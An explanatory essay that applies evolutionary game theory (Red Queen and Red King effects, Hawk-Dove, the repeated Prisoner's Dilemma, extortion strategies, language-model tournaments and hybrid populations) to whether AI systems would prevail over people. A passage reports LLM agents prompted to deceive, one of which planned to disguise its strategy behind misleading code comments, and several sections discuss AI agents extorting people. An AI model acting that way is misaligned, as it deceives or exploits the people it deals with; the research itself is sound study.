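A common argument is that AI systems will prevail over people because AI changes faster. Biologists have studied pairs of species that evolve at different speeds, and whether the faster one gains the advantage depends on whether the two are in an arms race or bargaining with each other.

### Arms races

The biologist Leigh Van Valen proposed the Red Queen hypothesis in 1973, naming it after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place. *Running with the Red Queen* (Brockhurst, Chapman and colleagues, 2014) summarises the idea that species must keep evolving to survive their evolving enemies, yet on average their fitness does not change.

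*The Red Queen and King in finite populations* (Veller, Hayward and colleagues, 2017) models such a race as a game in which one side scores 1 when the two strategies match and the other scores 1 when they differ. Whoever is losing gains by switching, so the populations never settle. Suppose people take ten days to find each countermove and AI systems take one. The AI side is then ahead for ten days in every eleven. Veller and colleagues' formula gives the same result in the long run. A population in which new variants arise r times as often is ahead r/(1 + r) of the time, provided that the populations are otherwise alike and a better variant is far more likely to take over than a worse one. They found that shorter generations, more mutation, stronger selection and a larger population all help in the long run by speeding up adaptation. Fraud, spam and hacking resemble this game, so the common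 argument that the faster side gains the advantage seems right for them.

### Bargaining over a shared benefit

In *The Red King Effect* (2003), Bergstrom and Lachmann studied mutualisms, in which both species benefit but may conflict over how the benefits are split. They found that the species that evolves more slowly is likely to get the larger share, because the faster one gives in sooner. One example is caterpillars that feed ants in return for protection from parasites. In the University of Washington's announcement of the result, *In mutually beneficial relationship slowest evolving species gains upper hand* (2002), Bergstrom explains that whenever some ants evolve to look for better food elsewhere, caterpillars come under pressure to offer more. If the ants stay, they eventually evolve to accept less.

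Hawk-Dove is a bargain of this kind, since both sides want to avoid injury but each wants the other to yield. Keep V = 4 and C = 10, with x the share of hawks among humans and y the share among AI systems, and let AI strategies change ten times as fast:

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(2 − 5y)

dy/dt = 10y(1 − y)(2 − 5x).

Suppose that 20% of each side are hawks. Hawks do better than doves on both sides, so the share of hawks rises on both, but it rises faster among AI systems. It passes 40% there after about 0.1 units of time, when only 21% of humans are hawks. From then on, human doves do better than human hawks, and the share of hawks among humans falls. By the time 99% of AI systems are hawks, 10% of humans still are, and that share keeps shrinking, so the AI side eventually gets everything the two sides are competing for.

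Now suppose that 70% of each side are hawks. Fights are so common that doves do better, and the share of hawks falls on both sides. The AI share drops below 40% while 69% of humans are still hawks. Hawks now do better than doves among humans, so the human share rises to 100% and the AI systems all yield. Adapting faster therefore hurts the AI side here, although it helped in the previous case.

At equal speeds, both of these starting points would lead to the saddle point at 40%, and any other start would favour the side with more hawks. To find the boundary at unequal speeds, divide one equation by the other and integrate. The quantity

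10 ln[x²(1 − x)³] − ln[y²(1 − y)³]

stays constant along every path, and the boundary consists of the paths that lead into the saddle. The AI side prevails if its starting share of hawks is above these values:

| Human hawks at the start | AI hawks needed, equal speeds | AI hawks needed, AI ten times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 1% |
| 30% | 30% | 13% |
| 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 50% | 50% | 71% |
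| 60% | 60% | 91% |
| 70% | 70% | 99% |

With a large difference in speed, the outcome depends mostly on where the slower side starts. The AI side almost always prevails if fewer than 40% of humans start as hawks, and almost always yields if more than 40% do. If every combination of starting shares were equally likely, the AI side would prevail in about 44% of cases, compared with 50% at equal speeds. That figure would not fall below 40% however much faster the AI side became, so the Red King effect is real but modest in this example.

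### Slowness as commitment

*The Cultural Red King Effect* (O'Connor, 2017) explains the effect with an example based on the economist Thomas Schelling's work. Two drivers race toward each other, and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. In a companion chapter, Bergstrom and Lachmann likewise describe slow evolution as tying a species' hands, which lets it commit to threats.

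As soon as an AI system stops fighting in the 70% example, it earns 0.6 instead of −0.9. Humans have the same incentive to stop, but the AI side retreats and removes that incentive before many humans act on it. Humans win because they adapt more slowly, even though they are no tougher. But adapting slowly only keeps a population doing what it already does, so in the 20% example it keeps humans yielding.

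The slower side does better still if the faster side can adapt separately to each of the slower side's members. In *A Slowly Evolving Host Moves First in Symbiotic Interactions*, Damore and Gore (2011) model hosts that each deal with their own population of symbionts, as people do with their gut bacteria. If the symbionts evolve much faster, the outcome is the same as if the host had moved first and the symbionts had replied. In Hawk-Dove, a person who always fights would face AI agents that have learned to yield, and would earn 4, while a person who always yields would face agents that have learned to fight, and would earn 0. Human hawks would then spread even if they were rare at first. In an arms race, however, moving first is a handicap, because the opponent can see what it has to beat. An AI agent that adapts to one user might therefore be easier for that user to bargain with than an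 agent that is the same for everyone, but more dangerous if it is used for fraud.

### When the effect reverses

Whether adapting faster helps depends on how damaging fights are. If a fight does 5 units of damage instead of 10, fighting is the better choice until 80% of opponents are hawks. When both sides start at 70% hawks, the AI side now passes 80% first, and humans yield. If all starting points are again equally likely, a very large speed advantage helps the AI side when V/C is above one half and hurts it when V/C is below one half, so the slower side benefits when fights are damaging enough relative to the prize.

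Gokhale and Traulsen (2013), in *Mutualism and evolutionary multiplayer games*, found that the number of players can reverse which species has the advantage. In their game, generous individuals share the cost of a benefit that selfish ones receive without contributing. With two players, the interior equilibrium has two-thirds generous individuals, and a species that evolves at an eighth of the other's speed has the advantage. With 20 players, one generous individual is enough to produce the benefit for everyone. The equilibrium falls to 6% generous, and the same difference in speed now favours the faster species. Gao, Li and Wang (2015), in *The shift between the Red Queen and the Red King effects*, added a reward for cooperation to a game with many players and found that a large enough reward returns the advantage to the slower species. Results for one person facing one AI system may therefore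 not apply when many people and AI systems interact.

The advantage may also not last. In the model of Veller and colleagues, chance occasionally moves a finite population from one convention to the other, so the starting point eventually stops mattering. When mutations are rare, shorter generations and more frequent mutation then have no effect on which side does better. The population that changes more often is usually the one whose switch brings the two sides to a convention, but also the one whose switch breaks it up, and the two effects cancel out. Differences in population size and in the strength of selection still matter, but their short-run effects are reversed. For populations of 50, this long run begins after roughly 1,000 to 10,000 generations. For large populations under strong selection, it can take too long to be relevant, so the short-run results are the better guide to whole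 societies.

### Majorities and minorities

People learn much faster than species evolve, and some groups have more chances to learn about others. In *Minority (dis)advantage in population games*, the philosopher Bruner applied the Red King effect to majorities and minorities. If a minority makes up 10% of a population and people meet at random, 90% of the people its members meet belong to the majority, while only 10% of the people majority members meet belong to the minority. The minority therefore adapts to the majority faster than the majority adapts to it, and in many cases it ends up with less, even though the groups have the same abilities and neither is prejudiced.

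O'Connor tested this with simulated individuals who remember their recent encounters and choose the best reply to them. In each encounter, two individuals each demand a share of ten units, and both get nothing if their demands total more than ten. When the possible demands were 4.5, 5 and 5.5, larger majorities were more likely to end up with the larger share, and for some settings this was nearly certain. When the lowest demand was 1 or 2, the effect reversed, although equal division was then the most common result.

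Initial hostility strengthened the majority's position. With a 90% majority and a lowest demand of 3, the majority took the larger share in about 20% of runs when first demands were random. This rose to about 85% as individuals became more likely to open with a high demand against strangers. Amadae and Watts (2022), in *Red Queen and Red King Effects in cultural agent-based modeling*, also found that a greater initial readiness to fight helped majorities in Hawk-Dove simulations with 200 individuals. Majorities did better when conflict was very harmful, and minorities did better when it did little harm. The effect of initial hostility fits the worked example, where the slower side prevails if both sides start out aggressive.

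*On the Emergence of Minority Disadvantage* (Mohseni, O'Connor and Rubin, 2019) provides some experimental support. In its 14 trials, 112 people played a bargaining game repeatedly, and members of minority groups received less. The researchers call the results statistically significant and suggestive.

The effect depends on how people learn. Bruner found none when everyone chose the best reply to the other group's average behaviour in each round, because both groups then adapt at the same rate. Feiten (2023), in *The Map/Territory Relationship in Game-Theoretic Modeling of Cultural Evolution*, criticises the whole approach. Defenders of these models say that they are structurally similar to real societies, that they have been empirically confirmed, and that they show how discrimination could arise. Feiten argues that none of these defences strongly supports the models in their present form.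 The criticism is stronger for models of humans and AI, because nobody has run a comparable experiment with them.

If the effect does carry over, AI systems could lose their disadvantage by becoming numerous. Suppose they adapt ten times as fast per encounter but outnumber people nine to one, and that everyone meets at random and treats the two groups differently. A person then meets AI systems nine times as often as an AI system meets people, which nearly cancels the difference in adaptation speed. The AI side's behaviour toward people changes only 10/9, or about 1.1, times as fast as people's behaviour toward AI.

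### What sets the speed on each side

In these models, speed means how quickly one side's behaviour toward the other responds to payoffs, not how quickly AI systems become more capable. If a developer released a better model every month without changing how its models deal with people, the AI side would not be adapting in this sense.

Different parts of an AI system change at different speeds. A developer can rewrite a model's standing instructions in minutes, but retraining takes longer, and a new release usually takes longer still. Between updates, a model that keeps no memory of its users may be the slower side, because people can learn its habits within days and work around them while it behaves as before. Companies that sell AI systems may also adjust them quickly in response to complaints, which would make the AI side quick to yield.

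People can change their habits quickly, but laws and institutions usually take years to change. This slowness can help humans when a law already limits what AI systems may do, because developers have to adapt to it. But a law that already gives way to developers would be just as hard to change.

Memory complicates the comparison between faster and slower adapters. O'Connor describes a bargaining model by the economist Peyton Young in which the group with the shorter memory gets less because it overreacts to the other side's occasional mistakes. AI systems that share complete records of past dealings could adapt faster than people and also be steadier when they have reason to be.

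Slowness may not spread even if it gives a group an advantage. Bergstrom said that he did not expect natural selection to favour species that evolve slowly. Veller and colleagues point out that slowness may be a public good. The whole population gains if it holds out, but each member may do better by adapting at once. For example, a person facing AI hawks earns 0 by yielding and −3 by fighting, even if people might gain by all refusing to yield.

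### Whether foresight undoes the result

In the replicator equation, strategies spread according to how well they are doing now, regardless of what will happen next. A developer that controlled all the AI systems could plan ahead. Suppose that, in the 70% example, it made every AI system fight from the start. Each would earn −0.9 at first. But human hawks would do badly, and their share would fall to 40% in about 0.42 units of time. The AI systems' average payoff over that period would be roughly zero, and their payoff would then rise toward 4. If their strategies had instead followed the replicator equation, their payoff would have fallen to 0.

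Holding out in this way takes coordination as well as foresight, because any single AI system would do better by yielding in the meantime. It also works less well if people look ahead too, because they may wait for the developer to reverse its policy if they know it can do so in minutes. To gain the advantages of slowness, the faster side has to credibly give up its ability to change quickly.

Foresight can be a weakness against an opponent who lacks it, because a player who expects their opponent to fight regardless does best to yield. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* examines games in which rational strategies compete with strategies committed to a fixed action. Once committed strategies are allowed, the rational strategies that were evolutionarily stable against other rational ones are no longer the only stable ones.

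People could use foresight in the same way, but they would have to act early. In the 20% example, if a law or a campaign immediately raised the share of human hawks to 50%, the AI systems would end up yielding, because they would need to start with more than 71% hawks to prevail. Without such a step, the AI share of hawks passes 71% after about 0.23 units of time, when only 19% of humans are hawks. Raising the human share to 50% would then be too late, and the human share needed would keep increasing. Slow institutions can hold a position well once they adopt it, but a faster opponent may leave them little time to do so.

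## Which strategies last in repeated dealings

Most of the models so far treat every meeting as a new contest. But people and AI systems often deal with the same party many times, and a strategy can then depend on what the other side did before. The standard model of such dealings is the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the player named on the left earns:

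| | other cooperates | other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3 | 0 |
| **Defect** | 5 | 1 |

In a single round, defecting earns more than cooperating, whatever the other player does. If a share x of the population cooperates, defectors earn 1 + x more than cooperators, so cooperation dies out under the replicator equation, even though two cooperators would get 3 each and two defectors get only 1. Repetition can change this, because a player who defects now may earn less in later rounds as a result. Suppose each round leads to another with probability δ. With δ = 0.9, a game lasts ten rounds on average.

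### Tit-for-tat and win-stay-lose-shift

Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. It won both of the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod organised around 1980. The expected totals for a game with δ = 0.9 show its strengths:

| | against tit-for-tat | against an unconditional cooperator | against a defector |
|---|---|---|---|
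| **Tit-for-tat** | 30 | 30 | 9 |
| **Unconditional cooperator** | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| **Defector** | 14 | 50 | 10 |

A permanent defector earns 14 against tit-for-tat, while users of tit-for-tat earn 30 from each other, so defectors cannot invade. Alternating between defection and cooperation would earn 26.3, also too little to invade. In shorter games, permanent defection earns more against tit-for-tat than cooperation does if δ is below 1/2, and alternation does if δ is below 2/3.

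Defectors are hard to displace too, since a lone user of tit-for-tat earns 9 against them, while they earn 10 against each other. But tit-for-tat spreads once it exceeds 1/17 of the population (about 6%), because its users earn so much when they meet each other.

Tit-for-tat's reputation may owe something to the choices Axelrod made in setting up his first tournament. Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer*, reanalysed data from that tournament and concluded that the strategy's success depends on the tournament's design, how success is measured and the exact payoffs.

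Tit-for-tat also performs badly when players make mistakes. If one of two players using it defects by accident, they take turns defecting and average 2.5 per round until another accident occurs. Win-stay-lose-shift avoids this by starting with cooperation, repeating its last move after earning 5 or 3, and switching after earning 1 or 0. If one of two players using it defects by accident, the victim earns 0 and switches to defection, while the other earns 5 and keeps defecting. Both then earn 1 and switch back to cooperating.

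With these payoffs, however, permanent defectors can invade win-stay-lose-shift. A player using the strategy alternates between cooperating and defecting against a permanent defector, so the defector earns 5 and 1 in turn. At δ = 0.9 the defector's total is 31.05, slightly more than the 30 each player earns when both use win-stay-lose-shift, and the defector keeps an advantage at any δ below 1. If mutual cooperation gave 3.5 instead of 3, two such players would each earn 35 at the same δ, and defectors could not invade.

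### Why no pure strategy is an ESS

Tit-for-tat resists defectors, but it is not an ESS. In a population without defectors, it behaves just like unconditional cooperation. Both strategies earn 30 from everyone they meet, so unconditional cooperators can become more common by chance. Defectors earn 50 from each unconditional cooperator. Once unconditional cooperators exceed 4/9 of the population, a rare defector averages more than 30 and starts to spread.

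Whether defectors can take over depends on how far the population has drifted toward unconditional cooperation. Defectors hurt unconditional cooperators more than they hurt users of tit-for-tat, so unconditional cooperators become rarer and defectors then face mostly tit-for-tat. If 70% of the population cooperates unconditionally when a few defectors arrive, then in the replicator equation for the three strategies, defectors rise to about half of the population and then die out, leaving 11% unconditional cooperators and 89% tit-for-tat. Defectors take over permanently only if unconditional cooperators have drifted above 8/9 of the population, or about 89%.

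Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987) proved the general result in their title, *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*, for games in which future rounds matter enough. A pure strategy prescribes a move after every possible history of play, but only one history occurs when two players using it meet. A variant that differs only after a history that does not occur between them earns the same payoff, so selection does not remove it. The variant may then do better than the original if a third strategy appears that brings about that history.

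Selection can favour a more forgiving variant of tit-for-tat even without chance. Tit-for-two-tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, behaves like tit-for-tat among cooperators. Suppose a few newcomers keep arriving who play suspicious tit-for-tat, which defects first and then copies the other player's last move. Against them, tit-for-tat gets stuck in alternating defections and earns 23.7, while tit-for-two-tats does not retaliate against the opening defection and earns 27. As long as these newcomers keep arriving, the more forgiving strategy spreads, which makes the population easier to exploit.

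The proof assumes that players never make mistakes. Boyd (1989) showed in *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game* that mistakes can restore stability. When players occasionally err, every sequence of moves occurs now and then, and a variant that responds badly to any of them does worse as a result. An AI agent that never makes a mistake might therefore do less to keep a norm stable than one that sometimes errs.

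### Weaker kinds of stability

No pure strategy here meets the strict definition, so theorists have asked how large a majority a strategy needs to hold its position. In *The Evolutionary Stability of Cooperation*, Bendor and Swistak (1997) found that strategies that cooperate first but retaliate need the smallest majority, while pure defection needs the largest. In the example above, tit-for-tat has to make up at least 56% of a cooperative population to stop defectors from spreading at all. This figure falls toward 50% as games get longer.

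A group of strategies can also be stable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes evolutionarily stable sets, in which the proportions of the strategies may drift but selection removes any strategy from outside the set. Mixtures of tit-for-tat and unconditional cooperation would form such a set if the share of unconditional cooperators stayed below 44%, but nothing in the model keeps it there.

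García and van Veelen (2018) conclude in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* that every Nash equilibrium of the repeated game can be overturned by some sequence of new strategies. When the list of possible strategies is unlimited, populations keep moving between equilibria with different amounts of cooperation, which their simulations support. They argue that the way new strategies arise affects the level of cooperation more than the players' cognitive abilities do. If that carries over to AI, smarter agents would not necessarily settle into more lasting arrangements, and the strategies that developers and users try next could matter more than the agents' intelligence.

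### Extortion and generosity

In 2012, as *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* recounts, the physicists William Press and Freeman Dyson proved that a player who looks only at the previous round can force a linear relationship between the two players' long-run payoffs. Researchers had studied the game for more than fifty years without finding the strategies that do this, which Press and Dyson called zero-determinant after a step in the proof. An extortionate zero-determinant strategy guarantees that its user's gain above the mutual-defection payoff of 1 is a fixed multiple of the opponent's gain above it.

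Here is an example in which the multiple is three:

| Previous round | Extortioner's chance of cooperating next | Change in that chance | Extortioner's gain above 1 | Opponent's gain above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both cooperated | 11/13 | −4/26 | 2 | 2 |
| only the extortioner cooperated | 1/2 | −13/26 | −1 | 4 |
| only the opponent cooperated | 7/26 | +7/26 | 4 | −1 |
| both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

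The third column is the extortioner's chance of cooperating next minus its last move, counting cooperation as 1 and defection as 0. To get the same number in any row, subtract three times the opponent's gain from the extortioner's gain and divide by 26. In the first row, this is (2 − 3 × 2)/26 = −4/26. Over a long game, these changes average zero, because the rate of cooperation cannot keep rising or falling. The extortioner's average gain is therefore three times the opponent's, whatever the opponent does.

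Against this extortioner, an opponent who always defects earns 1. One who always cooperates earns 1.91, the most any opponent can get, while the extortioner earns 3.73. So an opponent who cares only about their own payoff learns to cooperate, which gives the extortioner more than mutual cooperation would.

A generous zero-determinant strategy turns the relationship around. It measures each player's shortfall from 3, the payoff for mutual cooperation, and accepts the larger shortfall itself. For example, a player can cooperate with probability 1 after mutual cooperation, 1/8 after being exploited, 1 after exploiting the opponent, and 1/4 after mutual defection. That player's shortfall is always twice the opponent's. The long-run averages per round are:

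| | against an extortioner | against a generous player | against an unconditional cooperator | against a defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Extortioner** | 1 | 2.20 | 3.73 | 1 |
| **Generous player** | 1.40 | 3 | 3 | 0.78 |
| **Unconditional cooperator** | 1.91 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| **Defector** | 1 | 1.89 | 5 | 1 |

The extortioner never earns less than its opponent, yet it does badly in a population of its own kind. Two extortioners end up defecting forever and get a payoff of 1 each, so generous players and even unconditional cooperators can invade. Adami and Hintze (2013) made this point in *Evolutionary instability of zero-determinant strategies demonstrates that winning is not everything*. They found that extortioners can be stable if they recognise each other and behave differently toward their own kind, but expected rivals to evolve ways around the recognition. Copies of one AI model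 might recognise each other more easily than animals do, so this exception could matter more for them.

The generous player never earns more than its opponent, but a population of generous players averages 3. An extortioner in that population would earn 2.20 and a defector 1.89, so neither can invade. In *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Stewart and Plotkin (2013) found that generous strategies do well in evolving populations unless the population is very small. Generous populations can still drift, because unconditional cooperators also earn 3 among generous players. Once these cooperators exceed 36% of the population, defectors can invade.

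Extortioners do badly against each other, but this weakness disappears when each player meets only members of another population. *Evolution of extortion in iterated prisoner's dilemma games* (Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, 2013) found that extortion then benefits the population that evolves more slowly, as in the Red King effect. Within a single large population, extortion helped cooperation get started but did not last.

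### People against extortionate programs

People do not always give in as the theory predicts. In an experiment by Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (2014), each participant played against either an extortionate or a generous computer program. The extortionate programs outscored all their human opponents. But they earned less than the generous programs, because people refused to cooperate fully with extortionate programs even though refusing lowered their own earnings. Refusing is an effective punishment because, in the example above, the extortioner loses three points for each point the person gives up.

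A later experiment got a different result. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports that extortionate programs earned more than generous ones when the game was long enough and people knew they were playing against a computer. Once people had learned how their opponent behaved, they cooperated about as often with extortionate programs as with generous ones. More than half of the extortionate programs averaged a higher payoff than mutual cooperation gives. People may be less inclined to punish unfairness when no other person can learn from the punishment, although the length of the game could also explain part of the difference.

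*Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* found that extortioners resist punishment if they earn a bonus for outscoring their opponents. A company that cares about beating its rivals, and not only about its own profit, has this kind of incentive.

Together, these experiments suggest that AI agents could realistically extort people in long dealings when those people know what they are facing. They do not show that extortion would last, because the programs were fixed and the participants could not switch to a generous competitor.

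### Tournaments with language models

Researchers have also entered large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, in evolutionary tournaments. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran seven such tournaments in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*. Most began with 24 agents, two for each of ten standard strategies and two each for a Google and an OpenAI model. Every agent played every other agent, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Before each move, a model received the rules, the chance that the game would end and the history of play, and gave its reasoning. After each phase, strategies with high average scores gained agents and those with low scores lost them.

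With Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini, the results after five phases were:

| Chance of ending after each round | Gemini's cooperation rate | OpenAI model's cooperation rate | Final number of agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 88% | Gemini 2, OpenAI 3, a Bayesian program 7 |
| 25% | 77% | 87% | all strategies still at 2 |
| 75% | 2% | 96% | Gemini 16, suspicious tit-for-tat 8 |

The Bayesian program guesses which of four simple strategies its opponent uses and plays the best reply.

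Gemini's behaviour at 75% fits the theory, because the chance of another round is then only 0.25, well below the 1/2 needed for tit-for-tat to resist defectors. The OpenAI model kept cooperating, and its agents were gone by the third phase. Suspicious tit-for-tat probably survived alongside Gemini because it opens with a defection and keeps defecting against a defector, so the two behaved almost identically and selection barely favoured one over the other.

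Payne and Alloui-Cros's reproduction rule offers a simpler explanation for the lack of change at 25% than their view that this level is especially favorable to stability. The rule multiplies a strategy's numbers by the square of its relative score and rounds to a whole number. Two agents become three only if their strategy scores about 12% above average, and drop to one only if it scores about 13% below. Smaller advantages have no effect, however long they last. Payne and Alloui-Cros also ran each main condition only once, so chance may account for some of the differences.

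In the last tournament, three models from rival companies played against each other and against the Bayesian program and a player that chose at random. Each type started with four agents. Gemini and the Bayesian program finished with six each, Claude 3 Haiku with five and the OpenAI model with three. After being exploited, Claude cooperated in the next round 63% of the time, compared with 47% for the OpenAI model and 9% for Gemini. All three models still cooperated in more than 92% of moves, which suggests that they adjusted to their opponents or rarely had reason to retaliate.

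### Programs that read each other's code

Software agents, unlike animals, can show each other their strategies before they play. In an open-source game, each player submits a program that receives the other's source code as input. One well-known program cooperates if the other's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two copies earn 3 each per round, while any other program that meets one of them gets at most 1. Two copies therefore form a strict equilibrium even in a single round, so the program is an ESS. Boyd and Lorberbaum's argument does not apply, because the program defects against any variant, even one that differs by a single character, so no variant can spread by drift. The program can also invade a population of defectors, since it does as well against defectors as they do against each other and earns 3 when it meets a copy of itself.

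Two developers who write their programs separately will almost never produce identical text, so a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself will almost never cooperate with another developer's program. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 to write programs that look for similarity instead. In ten 20-round games, separately written programs cooperated on 85.5% of moves.

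In Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's main experiments, agents based on the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play a ten-round game. They played the game ten times, revising their programs each time after seeing the opponent's last one. Some agents were told to maximise their score, some to do so cooperatively and without deception, and some to deceive when it helped. The deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents. In one game, though, a deceptive agent planned to disguise a search through its opponent's possible replies with comments describing a simple rule. Published code makes a strategy visible, but readers may still misunderstand it. When the researchers asked models whether a given program would keep cooperating with a cooperator for ten rounds, the best model was right about 88% of the time.

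They then measured the average payoff of each type against each other type and entered these payoffs into the replicator equation. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents and a population of deceptive agents were both stable, so the outcome depends on the starting mix. They also tested the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid collecting coins. Any coin earns 1 point, but taking a coin of the other player's colour takes 2 points from that player. In this game, the plain score-maximisers took over from every starting mix. One possible reason is that a program can express retaliation in a line or two in the Prisoner's Dilemma, while the Coin Game also requires planning movements on the grid. Agents trained to cooperate could therefore persist in one setting and lose in another that poses much the same dilemma.

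### Newer models and different prompts

Models can also write complete strategies instead of choosing single moves. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025), models wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies, which a model then turned into code. Twelve agents, each with one of these three attitudes, then competed in a Moran process until they all had the same attitude. For every match, each agent drew a random strategy from the set for its attitude.

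*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) repeated this with four newer models and 500 runs per condition. Each strategy came from a direct request, a request disguised as a story such as a trade negotiation, or asking the model to criticise and rewrite its first answer. The table gives the percentage of runs in which aggressive agents took over in selected cases. "Mistakes" means that each move had a 10% chance of being reversed.

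| | 4 of 12 aggressive at the start | the same, with mistakes | 8 of 12 aggressive at the start | the same, with mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **By chance alone** | 33 | 33 | 67 | 67 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6, direct** | 2 | 24 | 12 | 60 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6, self-criticism** | 23 | 29 | 59 | 62 |
| **GPT-5.4 Mini, direct** | 2 | 14 | 22 | 52 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash, direct** | 2 | 20 | 24 | 61 |
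| **Gemini 2.5 Flash, story** | 24 | 40 | 65 | 77 |

Zúñiga Bolívar concludes that the models have a cooperative bias, since cooperative agents took over more often than either of the other types in ten of twelve combinations of model and prompt. That count is weaker evidence than it looks, because cooperative and neutral strategies nearly always cooperate with each other. Selection therefore barely distinguishes them, and chance often decides which one takes over. With Claude's direct strategies, cooperative and neutral agents each took over in 49% of runs. The finding that aggressive agents rarely took over is more solid.

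Even this may mean only that the models wrote poor aggressive strategies. The aggressive strategies Claude wrote directly averaged 1.89 per round against cooperative strategies, which earned 2.98 from each other. After self-criticism, the aggressive strategies earned 2.82, which closed most of the gap. The same model can therefore look highly resistant to aggression or hardly resistant at all, depending on the wording of the request.

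The choice of model used to translate strategies into code can also affect which strategies win. *Not a Monolith* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) tested four Chinese models and used a single model to translate all their strategies. Cooperative agents were the most frequent winners in six of twelve combinations, but in nine of twelve when a different model did the translation. Models from the same country also differed clearly. With direct requests and equal starting numbers, aggressive agents took over in 1% of runs for Qwen3-Max and 9% for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

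To limit the effect of wording, *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) had the models choose between "blue" and "yellow" without seeing the name of the game. Behavior also differs between versions of a model. In the tournaments of Payne and Alloui-Cros, Gemini 1.5 Flash cooperated in 63% of moves when each round had a 10% chance of being the last, and its successor cooperated in 85%. A developer who relies on results from an older version could be wrong about a newer one.

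Larger groups make cooperation harder to maintain. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated 512 users who each chose a model and a selfish or collective attitude, and who copied the choices of more successful users. In one of their three games, each contribution is doubled and split equally among the group, so a contributor gets back half of it in a group of 4 but only about 3% in a group of 64. The share of users with a collective attitude ended at 40% in the small groups and 11% in the large ones. Selfish users also dominated the large groups in the other two games. Players in these games see only how many others cooperated, so they cannot punish a particular defector as tit-for-tat does.

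These tournaments all test stability only against the strategies entered. Adding one more prompt, model or hand-written program could change the winner, and García and van Veelen's result suggests that some addition would. The tournaments are better for finding weaknesses, such as the OpenAI model's continued cooperation when games were almost certain to end, than for predicting which strategies will last. They also leave out people, whose willingness to punish extortion at their own expense changed the results in laboratory experiments.

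## Hybrid populations in which people adapt and AI agents keep fixed rules

The most common formal model of people and AI together is a hybrid population. The people copy others who earn more, while a fixed number of AI agents never change their rule, like the extortionate programs in the experiments above.

### One step of copying

*Discriminatory or Samaritan* (Booker, Miranda and colleagues, 2023) uses a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating lowers a player's payoff by c and raises the other player's by b. In an example with c = 1 and b = 2, the population has 90 people, half of whom cooperate at first, and 10 AI agents that always cooperate. Everyone plays everyone. Defectors receive about as much help as cooperators but give none, so they earn about 1 more per game.

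At each step, one person compares payoffs with an individual picked at random, who may be a person or an AI agent. If the other individual earns d more, the person adopts their strategy with probability

1/(1 + e^(−βd)).

The intensity of selection, β, measures how strongly payoffs affect copying. At β = 0, people copy the other individual half the time, whatever that individual earns. At β = 1, they copy an individual who earns 1 more than they do 73% of the time and one who earns 1 less 27% of the time. At β = 5, the probabilities are 99.3% and 0.7%.

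A step adds a cooperator if a defector is picked (50%), is paired with a cooperator (55%, counting the agents), and copies them. At β = 0.1, the chance of adding a cooperator is 13.1% and the chance of losing one is 11.8%, so cooperation tends to spread even though cooperators get lower payoffs. Without the agents, the chance of adding one would be 11.9% and the chance of losing one 13.1%, so cooperation would decline. At β = 1, cooperation declines even with the agents, because the chances are 7.4% and 16.4%.

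The agents have this effect because a person who meets one may copy it and start to cooperate, but agents never copy people, so they never start to defect.

In a large population, cooperation settles where the gains and losses balance. If AI agents make up a share α of the population, the share of people who cooperate is then

x = α / [(1 − α)(e^(βc) − 1)],

or 100% if the formula gives more than 1. With c = 1, the results are:

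| AI agents' share of the population | People cooperating, β = 0.1 | β = 1 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 3% | under 0.1% |
| 10% | 100% | 6% | under 0.1% |
| 30% | 100% | 25% | 0.3% |
| 50% | 100% | 58% | 0.7% |

Everyone cooperates once α reaches 1 − e^(−βc), which is 9.5% at β = 0.1, 63% at β = 1 and 99.3% at β = 5. Booker and colleagues' general formula gives the same threshold, but an error in the simplified version printed after it makes the threshold fall as β rises.

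### Helping everyone or only cooperators

Booker and colleagues compare these agents, which they call Samaritan, with "Discriminatory" agents, which cooperate only with cooperators. They assume that Discriminatory agents can tell perfectly which people are cooperators, and that nobody learns a new strategy from a Discriminatory agent, since it treats each person as that person treats others.

Selective agents therefore affect cooperation only through payoffs. A cooperator gains b from each of them and a defector gains nothing, so cooperators earn αb − c more than defectors on average. Cooperation takes over if α is above c/b and dies out if α is below it. With c = 1, the threshold share of selective agents is half the population when b = 2 and a fifth when b = 5, whatever the value of β.

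This explains Booker and colleagues' main result, that in calculations for 100 people, agents that help everyone produce more cooperation than selective agents when β is low and less when it is high. With b = 2 and β at about 0.7, it takes the same number of either kind of agent to make everyone cooperate. In simulations on two kinds of network, where individuals play only their neighbours, agents that help everyone also do much better at low β.

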